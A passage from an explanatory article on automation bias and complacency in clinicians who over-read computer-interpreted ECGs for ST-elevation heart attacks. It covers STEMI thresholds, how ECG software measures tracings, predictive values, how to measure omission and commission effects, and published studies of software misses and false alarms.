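# Automation complacency in computer-read electrocardiograms and missed ST elevation

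## The electrocardiogram, ST elevation and the machine's preliminary reading

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It takes about ten seconds and is the first test for almost everyone who comes to a hospital with chest pain. Most electrocardiographs have software that measures the waves and prints a preliminary diagnosis, called the machine reading, at the top of the page. A clinician then reviews the tracing and confirms or corrects the machine reading, a step called the over-read. The software is often wrong, and a clinician who relies on it can report or treat a finding that he or she cannot see on the tracing, or never examine the part that would reveal a heart attack because the software did not flag it. Automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system because people trust it, is a common explanation for such mistakes.

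McLaren (2022), in a teaching series for emergency physicians, described a previously healthy 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion. The patient had one ECG at a family doctor's office and another on arrival in the emergency department, when the pain had eased. The printed diagnosis was "normal". Physicians usually have a few seconds to read such a page, often while looking after another patient. The first tracing showed warning signs, including a slight rise of the ST segment (the stretch after the main spike of each heartbeat), but they had faded by the second. The team missed them and relied on repeated blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Troponin rose from 75 to 500 and then to 5,000. The next day, an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries with injected dye) showed a 99% blockage in the artery that supplies the front of the heart. Treatment came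 22 hours after arrival. McLaren's account does not prove that the word "normal" caused the miss, because the signs were subtle and a physician could have overlooked them on an unlabelled page too.

### What the twelve leads record

The standard ECG uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six across the chest. The machine combines their signals into twelve leads, each of which shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Leads II, III and aVF view the lower wall, V1 to V4 view the front wall and the partition between the ventricles, and I, aVL, V5 and V6 view the left side. The twelfth, aVR, views the heart from the right shoulder. Leads that view neighbouring regions are called "contiguous". None of the twelve directly views the back of the heart.

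Each heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves in every lead. The P wave, a small bump, marks the activation of the upper chambers. The QRS complex, a sharp spike lasting about a tenth of a second, follows as activation spreads through the ventricles, the pumping chambers. The QRS complex ends at a corner called the J point, and the ST segment runs from there to the T wave, a broader hump produced as the ventricles recover. In a healthy heart the ST segment is nearly flat, because almost all the ventricular muscle is then in the same electrical state and very little current flows between regions. On standard paper, one millimetre of height equals a tenth of a millivolt.

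A blocked artery breaks that uniformity. Heart muscle needs a constant supply of oxygen to run the pumps that hold its cells at a resting voltage of about −90 millivolts. Within minutes of losing that supply, the muscle leaks potassium, its resting voltage drifts towards zero, and its active phase grows weaker and shorter. Injured and healthy regions now have different voltages, so current flows between them. In the leads that face the injury, this current lowers the baseline between beats and raises the line during the ST segment. An ECG machine treats the baseline as zero wherever it lies, so both effects appear on paper as a raised ST segment.

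Whether the ST segment rises or falls depends on how deep the injury goes. Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes*, the current American treatment guideline, that a complete blockage typically deprives the whole thickness of the heart wall of blood, whereas a partial one may affect only the inner layer. Injury through the full wall raises the ST segment in the leads that face it, while injury to the inner layer tends to depress it. Elevation seen from one side can also look like depression from the other, so a heart attack in the back wall may show up only as ST depression in leads V1 to V3.

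### The thresholds for STEMI

An ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) is a heart attack that doctors diagnose by ST elevation above set thresholds and treat by urgently reopening the artery. Rao and colleagues require new, or presumably new, elevation at the J point in at least two contiguous leads. The height depends on the lead and, in V2 and V3, on the patient:

| Leads | Patient | Minimum ST elevation |
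|---|---|---|
| V2 and V3 | Men under 40 | 2.5 mm |
| V2 and V3 | Men aged 40 or over | 2 mm |
| V2 and V3 | Women of any age | 1.5 mm |
| All other leads | Everyone | 1 mm |

V2 and V3 have higher thresholds because many healthy people, especially young men, have some ST elevation there. The guideline adapted these figures from a 2018 international definition of myocardial infarction, which a new edition replaced in August 2026. The highlights in ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) cover troponin limits, the classification of heart attacks and the diagnosis of silent ones, but do not mention ST thresholds, so the table gives the thresholds as the 2025 guideline states them.

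The STEMI thresholds are a stand-in for a closed artery, which the ECG cannot show directly. In *From ST-Segment Elevation MI to Occlusion MI*, McLaren, Nunes de Alencar and colleagues (2024) trace the practice back a generation to the arrival of clot-dissolving drugs, when ST elevation gave doctors a fast surrogate for acute occlusion. McLaren and colleagues favour a different category, occlusion MI (OMI), which is a heart attack from an acutely blocked coronary artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI thresholds.

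A blocked artery can fail to produce enough ST elevation to meet the thresholds for several reasons. Some arteries supply parts of the heart that the twelve leads record poorly. For a suspected blockage of the left circumflex artery, which often supplies the back wall, Rao and colleagues advise placing extra electrodes (leads V7 to V9) on the patient's back, particularly when V1 to V3 show isolated ST depression of half a millimetre or more. In other patients the ST segment rises too little, or the T waves enlarge before the ST segment has moved much. An artery can also close, partly reopen and close again, while an ECG records only ten seconds. Some patients already have an abnormal ST segment. Left bundle branch block, an electrical conduction fault that delays activation of the left ventricle, shifts the ST segment by itself and can hide a new injury.

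McLaren cites a study of emergency calls for suspected STEMI in which a quarter of first tracings did not meet the thresholds but were diagnostic of OMI. The study included only patients whose doctors eventually made the call, so the figure leaves out any occlusion that nobody acted on. The thresholds also give false positives, because pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), thickened heart muscle and early repolarisation (a harmless variant common in the young) can all raise the ST segment while every artery is open.

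There is a reasonable case for keeping the millimetre thresholds for ST elevation. Two readers with a ruler can agree on whether a tracing meets them, whereas nobody can be certain of an occlusion until the angiogram, after the ECG has already been used to guide treatment. Thresholds are also easier to program than "swollen" T waves, to which the guideline attaches no number. Software that tests for STEMI therefore misses some occlusions because the criterion does, and would miss them even if it measured every tracing perfectly.

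### Why minutes matter

Heart muscle continues to die while an artery stays shut. For patients with STEMI who undergo an emergency procedure to reopen the artery, Rao and colleagues report that each 30 minutes of delay is associated with a 7.5% rise in the relative risk of death within a year, so a 10% risk would become 10.75%. The increase is far larger in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer supply the body with enough blood. Among those patients, an observational analysis that the guideline cites found three to four additional deaths per 100 for every ten minutes of delay beyond the first hour.

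Under the guideline, a trained clinician should therefore record and interpret an ECG within 10 minutes of first medical contact, which may happen in an ambulance or at the hospital door. The first device used to open the artery should be at work inside it within 90 minutes of that contact, or within 120 minutes if the patient has to transfer from a hospital that cannot do the procedure. If doctors cannot meet the 120-minute limit and symptoms began less than 12 hours ago, they should give a clot-dissolving drug, unless the patient has a condition that makes bleeding too dangerous. They should not wait for troponin results when the ECG already shows a STEMI.

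Patients whose ECG does not show STEMI enter a slower schedule. Under the guideline, an angiogram within 24 hours is reasonable for those at high risk. McLaren's patient, admitted with a diagnosis of heart attack without ST elevation, waited 22 hours, which was on time by that schedule. Such patients could qualify for faster treatment, because the guideline calls for angiography within two hours if pain persists despite treatment or the patient is unstable, whatever the ST segment shows. But someone has to recognise that the exception applies, which is harder when the pain comes and goes.

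A reassuring reading of the first ECG, whether by a clinician or a computer, does not rule out STEMI. In a large American registry that Rao and colleagues cite, 11% of patients eventually diagnosed with STEMI had a first ECG that did not show it. Of those patients, 72.4% had a diagnostic ECG within 90 minutes of the first. The guideline therefore recommends repeat ECGs when suspicion remains.

### How a conventional program reads a tracing

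*Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021), a Japanese task force report, traces computer interpretation back to 1960. Programs in this tradition apply explicit rules to measurements, while newer ones learn patterns from large collections of labelled tracings. Manufacturers keep the details private, so outsiders can describe the general sequence of steps but usually cannot explain why a program misread a particular tracing.

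The program first filters the signal. One filter removes interference from the mains supply, another removes noise from tense muscles, and a third removes the slow drift that breathing and loose electrodes cause. Katoh and colleagues note that machines sometimes apply these filters automatically. Because the ST segment is also a slow feature of the tracing, a drift filter with the wrong setting can distort it upwards or downwards before it is measured.

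Next the program finds the heartbeats by detecting the steep slopes of the QRS complex. It sorts the beats by shape, discards the odd ones and merges the rest into one representative beat for each lead. Averaging *n* beats reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so averaging nine beats cuts it to a third. Averaging works well when the rhythm is steady, but badly when the program has mistaken interference for a beat. Katoh and colleagues point out that specialists still disagree about how many beats to use and from which leads.

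The program then marks where each wave starts and stops, including the J point. A human reader finds the J point by eye as the bend at the end of the QRS complex, while software locates it from changes in slope. Sometimes there is no clear bend. If the line is still climbing by 1 mm every 10 milliseconds as the QRS complex ends, placing the marker 10 milliseconds too late adds 1 mm of apparent ST elevation, enough on its own to reach the threshold in most leads.

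Once the boundaries are set, the measurements are simple arithmetic. The program measures the height of the ST segment at the J point, and often at fixed intervals after it, relative to the baseline before the QRS complex. It also measures the size and duration of the other waves. McLaren considers measurement the software's real strength. The software is generally reliable for heart rate, intervals and electrical axis (the overall direction of activation), but less so for rhythms other than the normal one.

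The program then applies its diagnostic rules. A rule for STEMI modelled on the guideline would check whether the elevation reaches the threshold in two contiguous leads, then look for bundle branch block, thickened heart muscle or the shape of early repolarisation before reporting a heart attack. It would also need the patient's age and sex, which a person types in. A woman with 1.7 mm of elevation in V2 and V3 meets the guideline's threshold, but if the technician enters her as a man, the same tracing falls short. Katoh and colleagues suspect that designers sometimes set their criteria a little wide because they fear that missing an important diagnosis would do more harm than a false alarm.

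Finally, the program prints its results as statements, often with an overall grade such as "normal", "otherwise normal", "borderline" or "abnormal". A statement that an urgent abnormality such as STEMI is present is called a flag. No equivalent statement is printed when a measurement falls just short of the threshold, so a reader who sees no flag cannot tell from the printed text whether the ST segment was flat or rose to a tenth of a millimetre below the threshold.

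The program also lacks clinical information that the physician has, such as that the patient is sweating or that the pain started an hour ago. It can compare a tracing with earlier ones only if it has access to them, and in McLaren's case the more informative ECG came from a doctor's office. McLaren's statement that software cannot make such comparisons goes a little too far, since Katoh and colleagues list work on a program for serial comparison from 1983.

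### From the technician to the cardiologist

*Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECGs are handled in a large American emergency department that sees more than 130,000 patients a year. A technician or triage nurse records an ECG for anyone with chest pain or other complaints such as breathlessness, fainting, unusual fatigue or jaw pain. That person takes the page straight to an attending emergency physician, who checks it for urgent signs. The page then goes into the patient's chart, where the physician who takes over the patient's care also sees it. A cardiologist enters the final interpretation in the medical record.

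The technician or nurse who records the ECG is the first to see the machine reading, and their job at that point is to pass the ECG on. When the emergency physician receives the page, the machine's diagnosis is already on it. Nobody along this route sees the tracing without the diagnosis unless they deliberately cover the text. The cardiologist's over-read may carry the most authority, but it commonly arrives after the emergency physician has decided what to do.

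In an ambulance, the paramedic sees the machine's reading first. Rao and colleagues recommend that ambulance crews who suspect STEMI alert the hospital from the road, so that it can call in the team that performs emergency angiography and reopens the artery, a step known as cath-lab activation. This saves time if the patient has a STEMI, but calls the team in unnecessarily if not.

### Measuring how good a reading is

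Studies of ECG software use a few measures that are easy to confuse. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients with chest pain, 50 of whom have a STEMI.

| | STEMI | No STEMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software prints a STEMI flag | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Software prints no flag | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 40 of 78, or 51%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 912 of 922, or 98.9%. A physician reading a flagged ECG needs the PPV, and one reading an unflagged ECG needs the NPV. Neither value measures sensitivity, the share of all STEMIs that the software detects.

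The predictive values also depend on how common STEMI is among the patients. In a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 have a STEMI, the same software would still detect 80% of them and falsely flag 4% of the rest, but its PPV would drop to about 17% and its NPV would rise to 99.8%. A program that never flagged anyone in that clinic would have an NPV of 99%, even though its sensitivity would be zero.

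A high NPV therefore needs careful interpretation. Deutsch and colleagues collected 2,275 triage tracings that one widely used program, Marquette 12SL, had graded "normal" or "otherwise normal". They found no STEMI among them, which gives an NPV of 100% with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%. This result is useful for tracings with those labels, but the median patient was 47 years old and 98.6% went home from the emergency department, so there were few STEMIs to miss. The researchers did not collect the tracings with abnormal grades, so they could not calculate sensitivity.

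All of these measures also depend on what the researchers count as the disease. Suppose that 20 of the 912 patients in the lower middle cell of the table had a blocked artery but an ECG below the STEMI thresholds, and that all 50 STEMIs were true occlusions. If the disease is defined as OMI instead of STEMI, the software detects 40 of 70 patients from the same tracings. Its sensitivity falls from 80% to 57%, but its NPV falls only from 98.9% to 96.7%.

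## What counts as automation bias or complacency in reading an ECG

The cardiology editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (Bittencourt, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each mistake that relying on a machine reading can cause. A clinician may feel compelled to report the software's conclusion without being able to confidently identify it on the tracing, assuming that the software reads ECGs better. Or a clinician may rely on the software so heavily that they don't properly assess a raised ST segment it hasn't flagged. To support the general concern, the editorial cites a 2004 study of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in which physicians left false readings uncorrected, but it cites no study of missed ST elevation.

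Researchers call the false report an error of commission. An error of omission is a finding missed because the machine did not flag it. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, traces the distinction to a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students did a simulated flying task, some with an unreliable automated aid and others with none. On some tasks the students with the aid made more errors, and they often followed its wrong advice even after learning that it was not fully reliable.

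### How bias and complacency overlap

Bittencourt defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated output over other cues, such as one's own judgment or a colleague's opinion. He defines automation complacency as undue confidence in or satisfaction with that output, which makes people less vigilant and leads them to accept results uncritically. He regards the two as expressions of the same phenomenon.

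The word "undue" is somewhat hard to apply, because we can't call a reader's confidence excessive without knowing how often the software is right. The definition also combines a feeling with a behaviour. A physician who trusts the software completely may still examine every lead out of habit, and then the trust does not harm the patient.

Bittencourt takes his definitions from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), which reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the two separately, treating automation bias as a special case of faulty decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both depend on how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias produces errors of both commission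 and omission when the aid is imperfect. They found both effects in experts as well as novices.

An emergency physician who receives an ECG while treating another patient may let the printed interpretation replace part of the reading. If the page is headed "normal", the physician can save attention by looking at the ST segment more briefly and returning to the other patient. If it is headed "acute infarction", the physician may look at the leads but stop considering other explanations once something seems to fit.

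In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of an aid after a run of correct performance. They divide the terms differently, associating wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. This division does not suit ECGs, because software that prints "normal" above a tracing with ST elevation has both given wrong advice and failed to give a warning. Goddard's definition of an omission error covers both possibilities. It is therefore safer to name the error by what went wrong in the clinician's report, and to use "complacency" only when there is evidence that the clinician checked less.

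According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case normal. The article describes people as least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, examined what makes people rely too much on automation. In the thesis that includes this review, Goddard identifies trust in the system as possibly the strongest factor. Confidence in one's own judgment reduces this reliance, so a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis is more likely to accept the computer's.

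The findings on experience and difficulty are less consistent. Inexperienced users made more of these errors in several studies, but they also benefited most from the aid, and in one experiment familiarity with a system made people monitor it less well. Bittencourt writes that the risk of automation bias rises with task difficulty, citing the review. The review generally supports this, but it also includes an experiment in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. The effect of training is also disputed. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency, whereas Goddard found studies in which training reduced both, though the reduction in complacency was clearer.

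### Comparing an aided reader with an unaided one

The machine's influence is the difference between readers' error rates with and without its output. The comparison is needed because someone who misreads an ECG with a wrong machine reading might have made the same error without it, as people also misread ECGs that carry no printed diagnosis.

For errors of commission, the comparison uses tracings on which the finding is absent:

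Commission effect = P(report finding | false flag) − P(report finding | no machine reading)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose 100 physicians read the ECG of a healthy young man with ST elevation from early repolarisation. With the printed diagnosis covered, 12 of them report a STEMI. Another 100 physicians of similar skill read the same tracing with a false STEMI flag, and 30 report a STEMI. The commission effect is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, or 18 extra false reports per 100 physicians. The other 12 false reports would have occurred without the flag.

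For errors of omission, the comparison uses tracings that do show the finding:

Omission effect = P(detect | machine silent) − P(detect | no machine reading)

"Silent" means that the software printed no flag for the finding, even if it printed other information. Suppose that 63 of 100 physicians detect a real ST elevation on an unlabelled page, but only 49 of 100 detect it when the software is silent. The omission effect is 0.49 − 0.63 = −0.14, so 14 more physicians in every 100 miss it. A negative effect means that physicians detect fewer real ST elevations when the software is silent. The effect could also be positive, for instance if the printed heart rate and intervals save time that the physician then spends on the ST segment.

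Studies often report such results as ratios. Goddard's review pooled experiments that compared wrong computer advice with no advice, and found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect decision by 26%. In the invented example, a 26% increase would turn 12 false reports into about 15, a commission effect of only 0.03. If 40 physicians in 100 had erred without help, the same ratio would add about ten errors. The pooled figure covers different kinds of clinical decision support, so it is not an estimate for ECGs specifically.

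The measured harm of the software's silence depends on the comparison group. Suppose that 90 of 100 physicians detect the ST elevation when the software correctly flags it, 63 detect it unaided, and 49 detect it when the software is silent. Comparing the correct flag with silence would show a drop of 41 points, but 27 of those points are the help that the correct flag gave, and only the remaining 14 are the harm of silence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, classes findings from trials without the necessary comparison group as signals for further research.

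Some researchers use each participant as his or her own comparison. Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing problems each. The doctors chose a prescription, saw computer advice that was correct 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases, or about 27 times. The advice was wrong in only 156 cases. If all the harmful changes followed wrong advice, the rate in those cases was about 17%. This figure is closer to the commission effect, which is measured only in cases where the machine is wrong.

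A before-and-after design also requires the doctor to give an answer before seeing the computer's. A physician who receives an ECG with the diagnosis already printed has no earlier answer to abandon, and may be easier to sway than one who has already committed to an answer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that a tool may have a different role in clinical work than in such experiments, so results from one role may not carry over to the other.

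### Other explanations for the same mistake

A physician who lacks the skill to recognise subtle ST elevation will miss it whether the computer reading is "normal" or absent. Sánchez cites research in which gaps in knowledge contributed to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases did. Subtracting unaided performance removes these misses, provided that the aided and unaided groups are equally skilled. Skill can still affect the size of the difference, because physicians who doubt their own reading have more reason to adopt the computer's.

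People tend to stay close to the first answer they meet, whoever supplied it, which is called anchoring. A referral letter that reads "probable heart attack" could lead a physician towards the same false report as a STEMI flag. The commission effect includes any anchoring that the flag causes, so it cannot show whether the physician gave the diagnosis extra weight because a computer produced it. To test that, researchers would need another group that saw the same wrong diagnosis attributed to a colleague. Goddard describes one study in which participants were predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one.

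With **alert fatigue**, staff who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore true ones. Goddard calls the result an error of dismissal, the opposite of over-reliance. On an ECG, this would mean ignoring a correct STEMI flag. The same physician could distrust flags and trust their absence, and both attitudes can come from experience of how often the program is right. In the invented counts used earlier to explain predictive values, about half the flags were wrong, but almost every unflagged tracing was free of STEMI.

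**Reasonable reliance.** Even someone who is sensible to use an imperfect tool will sometimes make errors because of it. In Goddard's experiment the advice improved 13.1% of decisions and worsened 5.2%, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. Ignoring the advice would have avoided the harmful changes but lost the more numerous helpful ones. Commission and omission effects measure how a wrong output affects readers, but they cannot show whether using the tool was unreasonable, because that also depends on how often the tool is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Bittencourt points out that missing a STEMI matters far more than missing premature ventricular contractions (early extra beats).

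Sánchez distinguishes sensible from excessive reliance by how clinicians use the system. In what he calls calibrated reliance, clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors their judgment and they defer to it when they disagree. He presents these as two ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician. A diagnosis printed at the top of the page makes calibrated reliance harder, because clinicians may see it before they have formed their own hypotheses.

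### Five cases

A physician may examine an ECG that the computer has labeled "normal" and judge the ST segment flat when it is raised. This miss is not clearly complacency, because the physician did look. The label may have made a slight elevation seem unimportant, or the physician may have lacked the skill to see it, and a single case cannot show which. In the invented example, misses rose from 37 to 51 per 100 when the computer did not flag the elevation. Assuming that the missing flag helped nobody, it accounted for 14 of the 51 misses, so a randomly chosen miss from that group would have about a one in four chance (27%) of being due to it. The physicians who missed the warning signs in McLaren's patient may also have looked and misjudged what they saw.

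A physician who reads "normal" in a list of results and never opens the tracing has not checked the ECG. This is complacency if the physician skipped the tracing out of trust in the software, but the physician might instead have been called to a cardiac arrest or believed that a colleague had already read the ECG. The classification does not depend on the result for the patient, so a physician who skipped the tracing out of trust was complacent even if it was normal.

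Because of a high NPV like the one Deutsch and colleagues reported, a department might adopt a protocol that lets an ECG graded "normal" wait without immediate review by a physician. A nurse who follows the protocol is doing the job as instructed, and it would be unfair to call that nurse complacent. The protocol can still produce an omission effect, which the department could measure by comparing detection before and after the change. Whoever wrote the protocol and decided how much evidence was enough is responsible for that effect. Bittencourt likewise asks health care organisations to establish suitable protocols and to use each tool in an appropriate setting. He suggests that an ECG program may be more useful in a remote emergency department without a cardiologist than in a large cardiology centre.

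The fourth reader is an expert who cannot see a finding the program flagged but reports it anyway because the program has the better record. This is automation bias under Bittencourt's definition, because the expert has put the program's output above their own judgment. It may still be reasonable if the record is for the same finding in similar patients. A good record for measuring intervals would not justify deferring to the program about a blocked artery.

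The expert's policy of adopting the software's answer has another drawback, even if the software really is better. Suppose the software misses 20 STEMIs in 100 and the expert, working alone, misses 30. If their misses are independent and the hospital acts whenever either one detects a STEMI, only 6 go undetected (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). If the expert always adopts the software's answer, the over-read adds nothing and 20 go undetected. In practice, the same faint elevations are difficult for both, so a separate reading would help less, and acting on either reading would also produce more false alarms. The expert could keep the readings separate by recording that the software flagged the finding and that he or she could not see it.

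Finally, a physician may miss an ST elevation that they would also have missed on an unlabelled page. The machine did not change the answer, so this miss contributes nothing to the omission effect. The physician may still have been complacent, for example by skipping the ST segment because the page says "normal". But even if they had looked harder, they would not have recognised the elevation without better training in ECGs.

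### How to tell that a reader checked less

A physician has to examine the ST segment and then recognise what it shows. The lack of a software alert could interfere with either step and produce the same omission effect. The invented figures below are per 100 physicians reading a tracing with real ST elevation.

| Situation | Examine the ST segment | Detect the elevation | Detection among those who examine |
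|---|---|---|---|
| No machine reading | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Machine silent, fewer physicians look | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| Machine silent, as many look but fewer recognise it | 90 | 49 | 54% |

The omission effect is −0.14 in both situations with a silent machine, so a researcher who recorded only final answers could not tell them apart. Only a drop in the number who look shows reduced checking in this simple form. A shorter or less careful look would also count as reduced checking, and would probably show up as poorer recognition.

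Eye tracking is one way to observe the difference. Davies, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Eye Movements and Electrocardiogram Interpretation Accuracy*, showed 11 common ECGs to 31 practitioners and recorded how their gaze moved from lead to lead. For each ECG, they measured how much these movements differed between practitioners who interpreted it correctly and those who did not, then compared that difference with 10,000 random regroupings of the participants. To test for complacency, researchers would need to assign the printed reading at random. If physicians spent less time on the leads with ST elevation when the printed reading was "normal" than when it was hidden, that would be direct evidence of reduced checking.

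Gaze is an imperfect measure, because a physician can look at lead V3 while thinking about another patient. Researchers could then show the physician the missed tracing again, without the computer's heading, and ask them to measure the ST segment. If the physician easily finds the elevation this time, they had the skill to detect it. Other signs of checking include asking for an earlier ECG, repeating the recording or placing extra electrodes. In a hospital, researchers could use software logs to see whether anyone opened the tracing and for how long, though someone may open a tracing without reading it.

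Agreement with the software is much weaker evidence of automation bias or complacency. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, an analysis of 159,630 finalised ECGs, found that physicians had modified about 30% of the machine readings. They could have checked some of the rest carefully and accepted others carelessly. The modification rate did not rise steadily with experience. It was 24.7% among physicians with less than 15 years' experience, 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% among those with more than 36 years. The rates alone cannot show who looked at the tracings or which changes were correct.

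Sivaraman and colleagues also object to treating reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting advice. A clinician may accept part of it, or respond to wrong advice by ordering a test that later corrects the mistake. McLaren's team, for instance, accepted a normal ECG reading but repeated the troponin tests. An agreement score would classify this as complete reliance on the machine, even though the team was still testing for a heart attack.

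To establish complacency, researchers must also show that physicians looked less because they trusted the software. They could test this by varying the software's accuracy and seeing whether physicians check less after a long run of correct readings, then more again when errors appear. Goddard found similar experiments, in which people monitored a system more vigilantly when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

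The participants would also need other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks competing for their attention, yet three of the four studies behind the 26% estimate gave participants only one task. Physicians reading ECGs in a quiet room have little reason to save attention. They could check every lead there but skip the ST segment on a crowded shift.

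## How often the software misses or invents ST elevation

Published estimates of how often computer readings are wrong vary widely. Rule-based programs detect 54% to 95% of STEMIs, depending on the study. In two large ambulance systems, only 51% and 29% of the STEMI flags were correct. The estimates vary partly because the programs differ and partly because researchers used different definitions of a correct answer.

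### Why a program misses a blocked artery

The simplest reason the software misses ST elevation is that the elevation is too small. *Causes of Prehospital Misinterpretations of ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Bosson et al., 2016) covers 44,611 cases in which Los Angeles ambulance crews recorded an ECG between July 2011 and June 2012. A University of Glasgow program (version 27) read the tracings and missed 47 patients who needed emergency angiography. In 40% of these misses, the ST elevation was borderline and below the program's threshold.

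In another 15%, the T wave was too tall relative to the ST segment. The program withholds the flag if the ratio of ST elevation to T-wave height is too low, presumably to screen out harmless early repolarisation. If the ST segment stays raised by 1.5 mm while the T wave grows from 6 mm to 10 mm, the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.15. T waves can grow soon after an artery closes, so this early sign of a heart attack may cause the program to withhold the flag.

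Some coronary blockages produce ECG patterns that rules about ST elevation don't cover. Emergency Medicine Cases, a teaching site, describes a patient whose repeat ECG the machine labeled "nonspecific". Leads V3 and V4 showed de Winter T waves, which are tall and symmetrical and follow a depressed ST segment. The angiogram showed a complete blockage of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart. The first troponin test was negative, but the level later peaked at 50,000.

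In other patients, the first ECG shows little or no ST elevation. *Diagnostic accuracy of a prehospital electrocardiogram rule-based algorithm for ST-elevation myocardial infarction* (Lai, Lui and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the Hannover ECG System, which reads the ECGs of chest-pain patients in Hong Kong's ambulances. Over three months in 2021, the program missed 22 patients whose final hospital diagnosis was STEMI. In 13 of them, diagnostic ST elevation appeared only on later ECGs in the emergency department. Of the rest, four had subtle elevation on the ambulance ECG, two had elevation in lead aVR, two had de Winter T waves, and one had a recording obscured by artefact (noise). It seems harsh to blame the program for the first 13, because an expert reading the same ambulance ECGs would probably have missed them too. But a clinician who treats the program's negative result as final and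 orders no repeat ECG will take longer to detect these infarctions.

A post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, *How unreliable are computer algorithms in the Diagnosis of STEMI?*, describes a 61-year-old man who arrived by ambulance with chest pain that was easing. The hospital's machine labelled his ECG "normal". A physician thought the T waves in V2 to V4 were too large for the small QRS complexes, so he or she looked for the ambulance crew's ECG. It showed a STEMI that had since faded, but the computer had labelled it a normal variant and suggested early repolarisation. An angiogram found a large clot and an 80% obstruction in the left anterior descending artery. All of the man's troponin tests were negative, so without the ambulance ECG the team might have sent him home.

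The program can raise false alarms as well as miss heart attacks because it applies the same thresholds whatever the patient's symptoms. Katoh and colleagues describe a 37-year-old man without symptoms whose ECG at an employment medical carried the diagnosis "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall". The ECG showed rather small upward spikes in V1 to V3 and slight ST elevation in V4 and V5, which the task force attributed to early repolarisation.

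### Why a program reports a heart attack that is not there

Bosson and colleagues sorted 585 false positives by cause. Artefact was the most common cause, at 20%. A loose electrode, chest hair, a tense muscle or a moving ambulance can shift the tracing by a millimetre or more, and the software may measure this as ST elevation. Early repolarisation accounted for 16%, probable inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it for 13%, thickened heart muscle for 8%, and right bundle branch block (a conduction fault on the right side of the heart) for 5%. The reviewers could not determine a cause for 12%.

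A cardiologist can often tell these conditions from a heart attack by features other than the height of the ST segment. Early repolarisation commonly leaves a small notch or slur at the end of the QRS complex. Pericarditis tends to raise the ST segment in most leads and lower the short stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex, whereas a blocked artery mainly affects the leads that face the area it supplies. In a thickened heart, the ST segment often shifts in the opposite direction to the QRS complex, so leads with a deep downward spike show elevation. Bosson and colleagues suggest that programs could make more use of the notches and the lowered stretch before the QRS complex. This would require the software to locate very small features reliably, often in a noisy recording.

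Other false flags come from measurement errors. The Los Angeles list includes marking the J point too early or too late in a wide QRS complex, and averaging the wrong type of heartbeat. Each of these errors caused fewer than 4% of the false flags.

The mix of causes differed in Hong Kong, where Lai and colleagues reviewed 255 false flags. Early repolarisation caused 38%, left bundle branch block 16% and a heart rate above 140 beats per minute 13%. At that rate each beat lasts less than 0.43 seconds, so the T wave of one beat can run into the P wave of the next, which leaves the program little flat baseline for measuring the ST segment. Artefact caused only 9%, partly because the researchers had excluded tracings that the software or the physicians found unreadable.

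### How accurate the STEMI flags are

Garvey, Zegre-Hemsey and colleagues (2016), in *Electrocardiographic diagnosis of ST segment elevation myocardial infarction*, compared three commercial programs on the ambulance records of 500 patients. For 151 of them, the crew had alerted the hospital to a STEMI that was later verified. The other 349 had chest pain that the crew attributed to reduced blood flow to the heart. The researchers judged the programs' answers by whether angiography found an artery responsible for the attack.

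The first two columns of figures below are the published results. The rest apply them to 1,000 hypothetical patients with chest pain, 50 of whom have a blocked artery.

| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Detected, of 50 | False flags, of 950 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 89% | about 35 | about 105 | 25% |
| 2 | 68% | 91% | 34 | about 86 | 28% |
| 3 | 62% | 95% | 31 | about 48 | 39% |

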